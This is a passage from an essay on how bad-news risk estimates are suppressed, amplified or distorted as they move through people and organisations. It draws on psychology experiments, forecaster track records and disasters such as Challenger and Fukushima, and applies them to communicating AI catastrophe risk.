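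Two features of the scenario limit how far its results apply to AI. First, the friend had failed through their own efforts and had little reason to blame the messenger, whereas an executive may well blame the researcher whose estimate delays a product. Second, the students only imagined the situation and reported what they felt and what they thought they would do, so the results don't show how often people follow through on their intentions. Whether the news was good or bad accounted for about 53% of the variation in how reluctant the students felt, but only 11% of the variation in how likely they said they were to share the mark, so people can evidently dread a conversation and still intend to have it.

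Both motives probably operate, and their balance depends on the relationship. Doctors have a professional duty to give bad news and seldom depend on the patient for their jobs, yet *Physicians’ Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* reports that they often understate how serious a diagnosis is because they fear the patient will lose hope. A scientist briefing a minister on extinction could have a similar fear. But the recipient of an AI forecast is rarely a friend or a patient, and the forecaster's job is often at stake, so self-protection should matter more than it did in Dibble's scenario. If so, anonymity would help more than that experiment suggests.

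There is also some evidence that written channels help when the messenger, not the recipient, starts the conversation. Sussman and Sproull (1999), whose work Dibble discusses, found that people who delivered bad news by email communicated it more fully and with less distortion than people who delivered it in person.

### How people treat the messenger

People have reason to fear that giving bad news will make them unpopular. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments which found that people dislike those who bring them bad news, even when the messenger is obviously not responsible for it.

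The first was a laboratory experiment for which the researchers preregistered their hypothesis and analysis, committing to both in advance. Participants could win an extra two dollars, depending on whether a number drawn from a hat was odd or even. One research assistant drew the number and handed it to a second, who read it out. Participants who lost found the second assistant less likeable than winners did, although that assistant had only read out the number.

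*"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes an experiment that tested whether bad news puts people in a bad mood and makes them dislike everyone present. Participants imagined a hospital appointment with two nurses, one who gave them the result of a skin biopsy and one who scheduled their next appointment. When the result was cancer, it lowered participants' liking only for the nurse who delivered it. A further experiment separated this effect from people's ordinary dislike of hearing something they disagree with.

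That last distinction is hard to make outside the laboratory. When a researcher tells an executive that a product has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the executive hears bad news and, quite often, a claim they think is false. If the executive then likes the researcher less, the experiments cannot show how much of the dislike is due to the news being bad. They do show that some dislike would remain even if the two agreed on every fact.

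John and colleagues explain the effect by a desire to make sense of chance events. Someone who loses a random draw looks for a reason, and the person nearby is easy to blame. Several results fit this explanation. Bad news increased the desire to make sense of things, and increasing that desire by other means increased dislike of the messenger. Surprise also increased the dislike. Participants who imagined an airline employee announcing a three-hour delay judged the employee more harshly if another plane had taken their flight's departure slot than if flights were still leaving in order. If the explanation is right, an executive would dislike the first person to bring an alarming AI forecast more than the tenth, who only confirms it. However, none of the experiments tested repeated warnings, and hearing the same warning ten times can annoy people for other reasons.

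People also imagined that the bearer of bad news had bad intentions. In one experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the next day's main headline in the *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who heard they had guessed wrong were more likely to think that the research assistant had hoped for that result, even though the assistant had no influence over the newspaper and nothing to gain. AI researchers who warn of disaster often have something to gain, so it is easier to suspect their motives, and the suspicion is sometimes justified.

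Making good motives evident reduced the dislike. According to Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News*, the researchers, for example, paid the assistant who drew the number if the participant won. An apology or an expression of sympathy wasn't enough. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Simple Way to Make Giving Feedback Easier* draws a simpler lesson from John's work and advises managers to begin by stating their good intentions. That may work between colleagues who already trust each other, but it requires more trust when the speaker, unlike the assistant with a stake in the draw, could be lying about their intentions.

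Explaining one's intentions does seem to help in some cases of mistrust. In *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism*, participants criticised for selfish decisions found the criticism more unfair when it came from a member of another group than from a member of their own. When the critics explained their intentions, that difference was no longer detectable. Warnings from an AI safety group to an AI company, or from a company to a sceptical legislator, also go from one group to another. But moral criticism is more personal than a probability estimate, and a listener who rates a message as fairer hasn't necessarily changed their mind about its content.

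None of this shows that people ignore messengers they dislike. John and colleagues mostly measured likeability. Warren notes that participants in one experiment also judged the bearer of bad news less competent, which threatens an estimate's credibility more directly. He adds that the researchers expected people to resist advice from someone they disliked. That is plausible but untested, since a patient may dislike the nurse and still book the operation.

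The bigger effect may be on the next messenger. Everyday Psych retells Plutarch's story of King Tigranes of Armenia, who beheaded the man who brought news of an approaching Roman army, after which "no man dared to bring further information". The king had presumably believed the first message, but the beheading cut him off from later ones. A modern employer can deter later messengers just by receiving bad news coldly or denying the person who brought it a promotion.

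### The smoke-filled room

In the experiments so far, the messenger knew that the news was bad. Evidence about AI risk is usually ambiguous, and people then look at each other to decide how worried to be.

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Bibb Latané and John Darley tested whether the presence of other people affects whether someone reports a possible emergency. Male students at Columbia University were filling in a questionnaire in a waiting room when smoke began to enter through a wall vent. Some were alone, some sat with two actors who noticed the smoke and went on writing, and some sat in groups of three real participants. The experimenters gave them six minutes to report the smoke.

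| Who was in the room | Reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant | 18 of 24 people |
| One participant and two passive actors | 1 of 10 people |
| Three participants | 3 of 8 groups |

People who were alone reported 75% of the time. If each person in a group of three had independently been as likely to report, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reported in only 38% of groups, even though participants coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window.

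When the experimenters interviewed them afterwards, those who had stayed put said they had decided that it wasn't a fire, and suggested steam, vapour from the air conditioning or smog. Each had seen the others looking calm and had presumably taken this as evidence, while the others were doing the same, which is an example of pluralistic ignorance. The participants' private estimates of the danger had fallen, so they weren't just keeping quiet about a fear of fire, and an anonymous survey halfway through would have found little hidden alarm. If something similar happens among AI experts, asking them in confidence for their real views won't recover the missing estimates, and it would be better to ask each expert before they have heard from the others.

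Later research supports the general effect but suggests it is smaller. Peter Fischer and colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis, *The bystander-effect*, pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise those more easily. That offers limited reassurance about AI, where the possible harm is enormous but the warning signs are open to dispute.

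Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it creates common knowledge. Smoke under a door may be better evidence of fire, since alarms are often false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky argued that no event would do the same for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He expected experts to keep disagreeing about how close it was until very late, so people who waited until worry was socially acceptable would wait too long.

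Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that the fire alarm is the wrong model for public discussion of AI, though she accepts that people in groups can get stuck, and calls them "groupstruck". People often respond to ambiguous dangers without a single decisive signal. They take in many smaller cues, talk to each other, and watch a few individuals act first. If so, improving those conversations makes more sense than regretting the lack of an alarm.

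The disagreement is partly about how much a cue has to achieve. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of several leading companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Afterwards people could more easily voice concern without seeming eccentric, which fits Grace's picture. But governments and companies didn't agree that it was time to act, the way people do when they hear an alarm. That is what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

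The experiment doesn't distinguish between them. It lasted six minutes, and the participants were students who had come for an interview and mostly didn't discuss the smoke. AI experts have had years to argue in public. Some have built careers on warning about AI risk, and a newcomer can easily find others who agree. The waiting room is a better model for a company meeting about whether to release a system, where time is short and everyone can see that nobody else looks worried. Evidence on whether AI researchers misjudge each other's views has to come from surveys.

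### Alarm that grows in the telling

Experiments with longer chains of people point in the opposite direction from the MUM effect. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier (2015) gave the first person in each ten-person chain articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person talked about it with the second, who talked with the third, and so on. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different from one chain to another. People also changed the message to fit their existing views of the risk, so they passed on their own judgement better than the facts. In the paper's computer simulations of this process, small initial biases tended to become extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

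In *Bad News Has Wings*, Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills (2018) tested how much the subject mattered by giving chains of participants balanced information to pass along about either nuclear power or food additives. Psychologists call nuclear power a "dread risk", meaning a danger that seems uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Messages contained more negative statements the further they travelled, and the increase was larger for nuclear power. People who knew more about the subject were less affected. Late in some chains, the researchers gave a participant the original balanced text along with the latest message, but this did not undo the bias.

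Extinction caused by AI closely fits the description of a dread risk, so these results suggest that estimates of it are filtered upward when they pass through many people. However, the experiments measured the tone of messages, not numerical probabilities, and a journalist may surround a 5% estimate with alarming language and still print "5%". The direction also depends on who is in the chain. Moussaïd and colleagues' result implies that sceptical officials would pass on a calmer message than they received, and worried officials a more frightening one. The original text did not correct the distortion, so the common remedy of attaching the full report to the briefing may not work.

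The two bodies of research seem to conflict because they put people in different positions. Rosen and Tesser's participants had bad news for the person they were talking to, while members of the diffusion chains discussed a danger with someone no more responsible for it than they were. Tesser, Rosen and Conlee had found the same contrast within a single experiment, in which participants readily told a third party the news they kept from the person it concerned. Plausibly, then, alarming AI estimates spread easily among journalists, campaigners and the public but meet resistance when someone has to take them to the people whose plans they threaten. A legislator who relies on the news could then overestimate the risk, while a chief executive who relies on staff could underestimate it.

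Harsh judgements can improve a speaker's standing. In *Brilliant but Cruel*, Teresa Amabile (1983) asked people to read edited excerpts from positive and negative book reviews. They thought the negative reviewers more intelligent, competent and expert than the positive ones, though less kind. This may differ from the finding that bearers of bad news appear less competent because Amabile's readers were watching someone else receive the criticism, whereas John and colleagues' participants had missed out on a prize themselves or imagined their own diagnosis. A researcher who tells a newspaper that AI companies are reckless may therefore look clever to readers but disloyal to colleagues, and would struggle to predict whether the warning would help or harm their career. Reviewers, unlike forecasters, also give their own opinion of someone's work, so some of the effect may come from showing critical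 judgement rather than from delivering bad news.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Recent tests of warnings about AI show more about how people respond to the message than about how they treat the person delivering it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* examines a Harvard talk on AI extinction risk. Among 89 attendees, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe if advanced AI develops unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. The shift was larger among people who knew less about the subject, much as in Jagiello and Hills's chains. The attendees had chosen to come and were hardly sceptical, given their initial median of 50%, and the speaker was a co-author of the study. Still, it is a clear case of people hearing very bad news and moving towards the speaker's view.

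Broader audiences are harder to alarm about existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, and warnings about jobs and children did best. This needn't reflect a dislike of bad news, since losing one's job or seeing one's children harmed is also bad news. The paper attributes the result partly to the fact that people avoid thinking about death and have nothing in their own lives to compare with extinction.

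Plausibility was also an obstacle in focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in August 2026. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that the firm had planned to start with people's present worries about AI and move on to catastrophe, but found that participants needed a real example of harm before catastrophe seemed believable. When the researchers added a story involving the AI company Hugging Face, participants began to mention *Terminator*, *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have prompted these references. If officials react the same way, they may disbelieve an unsupported estimate because it sounds like a film plot, even if they have nothing against the person who gives it.

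The nearest thing to evidence about messengers is a survey of American adults, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025). One in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and non-profit organisations, international bodies and independent technology journalists. Few of these would profit directly from selling AI, which fits the laboratory finding that evident good motives protect a messenger. But people may say they trust academics in general and still dismiss an academic who tells them something frightening. To test this, researchers would have to give people the same AI risk estimate from different messengers, then measure how much they believed it and whether they would consult that messenger again, as well as how much they liked the messenger.

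## Records of analysts, weather forecasters and engineers

People who forecast for a living may lose a promotion or a client by passing on bad news, whereas people in laboratory experiments have little to lose. Some professions also keep records of who predicted what, so researchers can check whether forecasts were biased in one direction and whether the bias benefited the forecasters.

### Stock analysts

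Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and investors use the forecasts to decide which shares to buy. Brokerage houses employ analysts and earn commissions when clients trade and fees when they bring a company's shares to market, so optimistic forecasts are good for business. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tested whether optimism also helps the analyst's career by following roughly 12,000 analysts at about 600 houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they looked at job moves. They counted a move to one of the year's ten most prestigious houses as a promotion and a move away from one as a demotion.

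Hong and Kubik gave each analyst two scores, averaged over three years. The accuracy score ranked the analyst against everyone else who had forecast the same companies' earnings. The optimism score was the share of the analyst's forecasts that were above the other analysts' average. Hong and Kubik controlled for experience, employer, year and the number of companies covered, and compared optimists only with equally accurate analysts.

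In a typical year, 2.7% of the experienced analysts at low-status houses moved up, and 7.8% of those at high-status houses moved down. Analysts with extreme records had quite different chances:

| Analyst's record | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate tenth | 41% higher | No clear difference |
| Least accurate tenth | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most optimistic tenth | 90% higher | 38% lower |
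| Most pessimistic tenth | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Accuracy helped analysts move up, which some regulators had doubted. But an unusually optimistic record was associated with about twice the advantage of an unusually accurate one.

The last row is the most relevant to whether people suffer for bringing bad news. Pessimists weren't clearly worse off than analysts with middling forecasts, but they missed the rewards that went to optimists. An employer can therefore filter out bad news without punishing anyone, and someone looking only for reprisals would miss it. An AI company could truthfully say that it had never penalised an employee for a high risk estimate, and still promote mainly people who gave low ones.

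Hong and Kubik think houses most likely rewarded optimistic analysts because they help to sell shares. They also point out that a convincing optimistic report needs a business model and projections to support it, so houses may partly have been rewarding skill at persuasion. Two other results fit the commercial explanation, though the statistical support for both is fairly weak. First, inaccuracy harmed analysts' careers less if they covered companies whose shares their own house had brought to market. Being among the least accurate tenth raised the yearly chance of demotion by about six percentage points for an analyst who covered no such companies, and by about two points less for one whose portfolio was 5% such companies. Second, the penalty for inaccuracy fell from 8.1 points before 1996 to 4.6 points during the stock market boom that followed.

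Competition seems to limit the bias. In *Competition and Bias* (2010), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk studied mergers between brokerage houses that had covered the same companies. The merged house usually needed only one of its two analysts for each company, and the remaining analysts in the market made more optimistic forecasts. Since the mergers had little to do with any one company's prospects, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of careers. An analyst who exaggerates presumably risks more when more rivals can contradict the forecast.

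Analysts also depend on the companies they write about for information. Ke and Yu (2006) examined analysts who started the year with an optimistic forecast and switched to a pessimistic one just before the company announced its earnings. Managers like this pattern because it supports the share price for most of the year and then gives them a target they can beat. The analysts who followed it made more accurate forecasts and were less likely to lose their jobs, whether or not their employer did investment banking. Ke and Yu inferred that managers rewarded these analysts with private information.

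If that's right, it is harder to judge forecasters by their accuracy, because those who please their sources learn more. Outside researchers who need an AI company's permission to test its unreleased systems are in a similar position. A researcher who gave an unwelcome estimate could lose access and would then know less than a more agreeable rival.

### Economists who stand out

Economists who forecast national growth usually have no single company to please and compete for attention instead. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum analysed 1,197 forecasts that 129 firms gave to *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. The newsletter prints forecasters' names and honours the most accurate one at an annual dinner. The business press also celebrates winners and rarely embarrasses those who do badly. A forecaster whose employer wants publicity therefore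 has reason to choose a number few others have chosen, as the theory of forecasting contests predicts.

The forecasts fit this explanation. Independent forecasters, who benefit most from publicity, were on average 0.82 percentage points away from the average forecast. Those at industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, were only 0.37 points away. Standing out didn't make forecasters more accurate. Over the whole period, the average forecast beat 37 of the 38 firms with long enough records. Four firms beat it in the first half of the period and ten in the second, but none did so in both.

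The forecasters furthest from the consensus did not consistently predict higher or lower growth. Employer type explained about 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in direction. Publicity therefore spread the growth forecasts out without moving their average much. When the consensus on an AI risk is already close to zero, estimates cannot fall far below it, so they have less room to balance out in this way.

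Forecasts do favour the forecaster's employer where the employer has a clear interest in the outcome. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, who found this bias to be systematic in exchange-rate forecasts. Ito could not tell whether it was deliberate or wishful thinking. A company that wants good forecasts might stop deliberate bias by changing what it rewards, but that might not stop wishful thinking.

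Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. He used *Business Week*'s year-end surveys from 1971 to 1992, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). For every ten years of experience, a forecast of economic growth was another 0.22 points away from the consensus, at a time when growth was often only 2% or 3%. But forecasters who stayed with one employer barely changed. The increase was concentrated among 11 people who founded consulting firms bearing their own names, which suggests that the need for publicity mattered more than age, although the group is small.

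Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark argued that a difference in method between the surveys could explain both results. One difference is that the Philadelphia survey is anonymous, so economists may stop showing off when nobody can see their names.

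Later evidence from the same survey makes that conclusion doubtful. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, reasoned that forecasters who want to stand out will make too little use of information that everyone has and too much of their own. As they predicted, respondents to the Philadelphia survey gave too little weight to the previous quarter's average forecast, which all of them could see, and overreacted to everything else. A general tendency to overreact to news would not explain this, because respondents would then have overreacted to the public information too.

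Gemmi and Valchev then ran the same test on the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts, which officials use to set monetary policy and release only after five years. They found no such bias. The comparison is imperfect because the Federal Reserve differs from private forecasters in many ways besides the delayed release, but it suggests that people forecast differently when their audience is a colleague with a decision to make.

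Anonymity failed in the Philadelphia survey because most respondents also publish forecasts under their own names and, for convenience, send the survey the same numbers. AI researchers who have announced a p(doom) in an interview may likewise repeat it on a confidential form, because they remember it or want to be consistent. Anonymity should make more difference for people who have never given a public figure.

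When forecasters exaggerate their private information, their individual errors largely cancel out in the average, which then reflects more of what each of them knows. Gemmi and Valchev estimated that this made the consensus 30–100% more precise than honest reporting would have made it. They also estimated that the forecasters' real beliefs differed 20–80% less than their published forecasts. A minister who saw only the range of forecasts would therefore think that economists disagreed more than they do, and AI experts who compete for attention could also disagree less than their forecasts suggest.

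### Experts in the media

Few decision-makers read a whole survey of forecasters, and many hear mainly from the experts whom journalists call. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Over nearly two decades, they gave him probabilities for tens of thousands of possible events, such as a change of government or a war. Experts in greater demand from the media were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues.

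Tetlock attributed this to how the experts thought. Those he called hedgehogs interpreted most events through one big idea and spoke confidently, while foxes drew on several ideas and hedged. Foxes forecast more accurately, although hedgehogs made better television guests. Experts' general optimism or pessimism about the world's future made little difference to their accuracy.

The finding means that journalists select for a trait that goes with overconfidence, though a correlation doesn't show that appearing on television makes anyone's forecasts worse. Laster and colleagues describe a similar possibility, which they call the "Rolodex hypothesis", after the desktop card index. A forecaster can become the reliable optimist or pessimist whom reporters phone for an extreme view, and never needs to be right. In a debate about AI, this would favour people who are certain of extinction and people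 who are certain that the danger is imaginary. This filter could hide the experts who would say 10% and explain why they were unsure, even if it left the average estimate about right.

### The chance of rain

Weather forecasters have an advantage over the others in this section because they give the same probability thousands of times and learn by evening whether it rained. Their 20% forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days they cover. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked about 169,000 forecasts from the website of The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, for 42 places over 14 months. When the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

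Chance can't explain a gap of that size. For *N* forecasts that all give the probability *f*, the share of rainy days should fall within

$$f \pm 2.576\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{N}}$$

The Weather Channel gave 4,930 same-day forecasts of a 20% chance of rain. If those forecasts were well calibrated, there was a 99% chance that rain would follow between 18.5% and 21.5% of them. A well-calibrated forecaster who had given only twenty such forecasts would still have about a 7% chance of seeing rain once or not at all, so that result would not be enough to show that they exaggerated. Most people who estimate AI risk have far fewer than twenty scored forecasts, and none about extinction, so an exaggeration as large as The Weather Channel's could not be detected in their records.

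Meteorologists often call this tendency "wet bias". Nate Silver gives a commercial explanation in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). People who get soaked on a day with a low chance of rain blame the forecaster, but people who carry an umbrella for nothing hardly notice, so the company has an incentive to overstate small chances. Bickel and Kim attribute the bias to software. Human forecasters at The Weather Channel changed the description of the day's weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a computer program, rather than the forecaster, adjusted the probability to match.

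Both explanations draw on Bruce Rose, a scientist at the company. He helped Bickel and Kim understand its procedures and later told Silver that an unbiased forecast would probably get the company into trouble. The two explanations are compatible, since a company has little reason to fix a tool whose errors please its customers. But the calibration data alone can't show that anyone exaggerated on purpose.

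The bias was also narrower than its reputation suggests. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, and the overstatement was concentrated among small probabilities, where most estimates of AI catastrophe also lie. A much larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), examined almost 13 million forecasts from 734 weather stations. The Weather Channel still overstated the chance of rain one day ahead in the cooler months, forecasting an average of 24.8% when it rained 21.6% of the time. However, it understated the chance by about one percentage point when averaged over one to nine days ahead. The government's National Weather Service understated it by between 1.7 and 6 points, partly because the study counted a missing probability on the Service's website as zero. The study left out same-day forecasts, so it didn't retest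 Bickel and Kim's most striking result.

Bickel and Kim also found that The Weather Channel avoided saying 50% in forecasts several days ahead, a distortion unrelated to optimism or pessimism. Seven days ahead, it gave a 40% chance 1,266 times and a 60% chance 564 times, but a 50% chance only 63 times. Customers may well read 50% as an admission that the forecaster doesn't know, even when it is the best estimate. An AI expert who privately thinks the chance of some harm is 50% could feel a similar pressure to give a higher or lower number.

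Listeners can allow for a soaking being worse than a wasted umbrella, so they don't need a forecaster to protect them by overstating a small chance of rain. If getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, it makes sense to take one whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. When the true chance is 5.5% and the forecaster says 20%, the listener carries an umbrella when it isn't worth the trouble. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a delayed product should argue for acting on a small probability. If they overstate the probability instead, an official who already takes precautions at 1% because the harm would be severe will count the severity twice.

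### Warnings before a disaster

The records so far include many forecasts that did not come true. Accident inquiries, by contrast, work backwards from a disaster to the warnings that came before it. Suppose managers across an industry overrule 500 warnings, and disaster follows five of them. Investigators will study those five and find, each time, a manager who overruled someone who was right. Each inquiry would read much the same if disaster had followed 250 of the 500. Accident cases can therefore show where and why an estimate got lost, but not how often an overruled warning is correct.

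Even if we knew how often warnings came true, that rate alone would not show whether the managers were right. In the example, 1% of the warnings came true. If each engineer had warned of a 1% chance of disaster, the engineers were perfectly calibrated, and the managers may still have been wrong to accept the risk. Judging either group would require all the estimates, written down before anyone knew the outcome. Companies with internal prediction markets keep such records, though mostly for ordinary business questions.

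**The space shuttle.** Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. This is the best-known case of a risk estimate that became lower as it moved up an organization. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman suggested that managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, which would mean they were shading their estimate for outsiders. Or they might have believed their own figure because they had so little contact with their engineers, which would mean the engineers' higher estimates were being filtered out before they reached them.

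Engineers also disagreed with each other about how likely the main engines were to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the chance at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Rocketdyne's engineers had the most to lose commercially, but they also knew the engines best, so their low estimate isn't proof of bias.

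The presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger accident found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision to launch never learned that engineers had originally advised against it. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, recommended not launching below about 12°C because cold might stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. The forecast was for temperatures near freezing. NASA officials at Marshall challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to confer privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then approved the launch.

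In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the idea that managers simply silenced engineers. She argued that both groups had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal, because shuttles kept returning safely with it. In her view, the engineers had helped build the case for flying, and on the night before the launch they had to argue against their own earlier judgement with incomplete data. That account is closer to the smoke-filled room experiment than to a group hiding what they believed.

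NASA's later reassessment supports part of this. Around 2010, its analysts recalculated the risk using everything the agency had learned since. They put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 10 per flight in the early years and about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. If the managers had adopted the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, they would have removed a thousandfold error but still underestimated the risk of the early flights tenfold. Changing how estimates pass through a hierarchy cannot reveal dangers that nobody in it has recognised.

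The flight record couldn't have revealed the remaining error. Challenger exploded on the shuttle's 25th flight. The probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss depends on the true risk per flight:

| True risk per flight | Probability of 24 safe flights, then a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.80% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% |

A single accident discredited the managers' estimate, but it was equally compatible with the engineers' figure and with one ten times higher. AI risk estimates differ by similar factors, and nothing comparable to a flight record exists for the worst outcomes.

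**The tsunami at Fukushima.** At the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), an alarming tsunami estimate did reach an executive. In 2002, a Japanese government panel concluded that a major tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off the country's north-east coast. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers had the effects at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant calculated. The result was a wave of up to 15.7 metres, while the company had prepared for 5.7 metres. The engineers showed the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, who decided to have a society of civil engineers study the method before the company built any defences.

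The study was still going on when TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

It's debatable whether this was a filter or a reasonable check on quality. The calculation depended on the panel's assumption that such an earthquake could happen where none was on record, which some experts doubted. Japanese courts have disagreed on the same question. In 2022, a court ordered former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but in 2025 a higher court overturned the order because it didn't think they could have foreseen the disaster. Criminal courts acquitted three of them, including Muto.

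But TEPCO applied its doubts unequally, since it kept running the plant on the lower estimate while experts reviewed the higher one. In 2012 the company admitted it had worried that if it strengthened a plant it had always called safe, local residents might become alarmed and opponents might sue. Accepting the higher estimate would have exposed TEPCO to these risks even before it spent money on a sea wall. AI companies that have told the public their systems are safe could face the same difficulty if an internal estimate suggests otherwise.

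An executive can also delay a decision indefinitely by calling for more research. Nobody at TEPCO had to say that the engineers were wrong. Whatever the executives' motives, a deadline for the review or a temporary defence during it would have made the delay less dangerous.

**The financial crisis.** The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn governments of trouble. It gave little warning of the crisis that began in 2007, and in 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office published an inquiry into why. Some staff told the evaluators that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Many also believed they couldn't be too critical of the largest member countries, whose governments in effect own the institution. The evaluators concluded that staff censored themselves even without open political pressure.

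Besides self-censorship, the evaluators blamed groupthink, weak analysis of the links between banks and the wider economy, and a widespread belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Economists who shared that belief had no warning to suppress. The interviews also took place after the crash, when people had an obvious reason to remember doubts they had kept to themselves. They are better evidence that staff feared speaking up than that many had foreseen the crisis.

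In 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned a conference of central bankers that new financial products and bankers' pay might be making a disaster more likely. The former US treasury secretary Lawrence Summers called the argument misguided. Rajan's seniority made it possible for him to give the warning, but the evaluators noted that it had little influence even on the IMF's own publications.

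### When the alarm was welcome

Intelligence agencies made the opposite error about Iraq. Their October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement for the US government, stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

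The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept at the time that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Department of Energy specialists thought the aluminium tubes that other agencies took for centrifuge parts were probably meant for something else. The classified estimate recorded these dissents, but a shorter public version released the same month left out much of the disagreement and many of the qualifications. Most readers therefore saw a more confident claim than the agencies had made in private.

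A presidential commission found in 2005 that analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged scepticism, though politicians had not pressed them to change their conclusions. The government was preparing for war, and the agencies had their own reasons to avoid a low estimate of Iraq's weapons. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before the Gulf War of 1991, and they had just taken the blame for failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. An analyst who dismissed a real weapons programme could expect much harsher criticism than one who raised a false alarm.

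In Washington in 2002, the reassuring estimate was the unwelcome one. People remember Iraq and Challenger because of how they turned out, so neither case can show how often alarming estimates are right or wrong. Iraq does show that an official can't infer from a subject's danger whether alarming or reassuring estimates are being filtered out. A high estimate at TEPCO threatened an existing plant and the company's assurances about it, while a low one in Washington threatened a war plan and exposed its author to blame if it proved wrong. An AI company close to a product release resembles TEPCO, but an agency whose budget or authority depends on the danger from AI has more in common with Washington before the war.

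## Expert panels on climate, interest rates and AI

Several agencies wrote the Iraq estimate together, and much of their disagreement was missing from the version the public read. Governments get much of their scientific advice in a similar way, from panels whose members hold different views but have to agree on a text. A panel gives experts with bad news some protection, because nobody has to deliver it alone. But a high estimate can drop out at several points, even if nobody tries to suppress it.

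### From many views to one text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, has published assessments of climate research since 1990. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments picks the authors. A government can decline to nominate people whose views it finds inconvenient. The authors work in small teams and mostly review published research, so an estimate that is too new or too speculative for a journal may never come up. Outside experts and governments then comment on the drafts. Finally, government delegates must agree by consensus on each sentence of the summary for policymakers, with scientists present to check that it still matches the chapters. At that stage, an oil exporter can press for milder wording, and a low-lying island state can press for stronger wording.

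The need for consensus doesn't in itself push estimates down. Suppose five panellists put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. They can all agree that their estimates run from 1% to 30%, but not on a single figure. If the panel thinks such a wide range looks like ignorance, it may leave the number out. If other risks in the report have numbers, many readers will then treat this one as zero.

### The side of least drama

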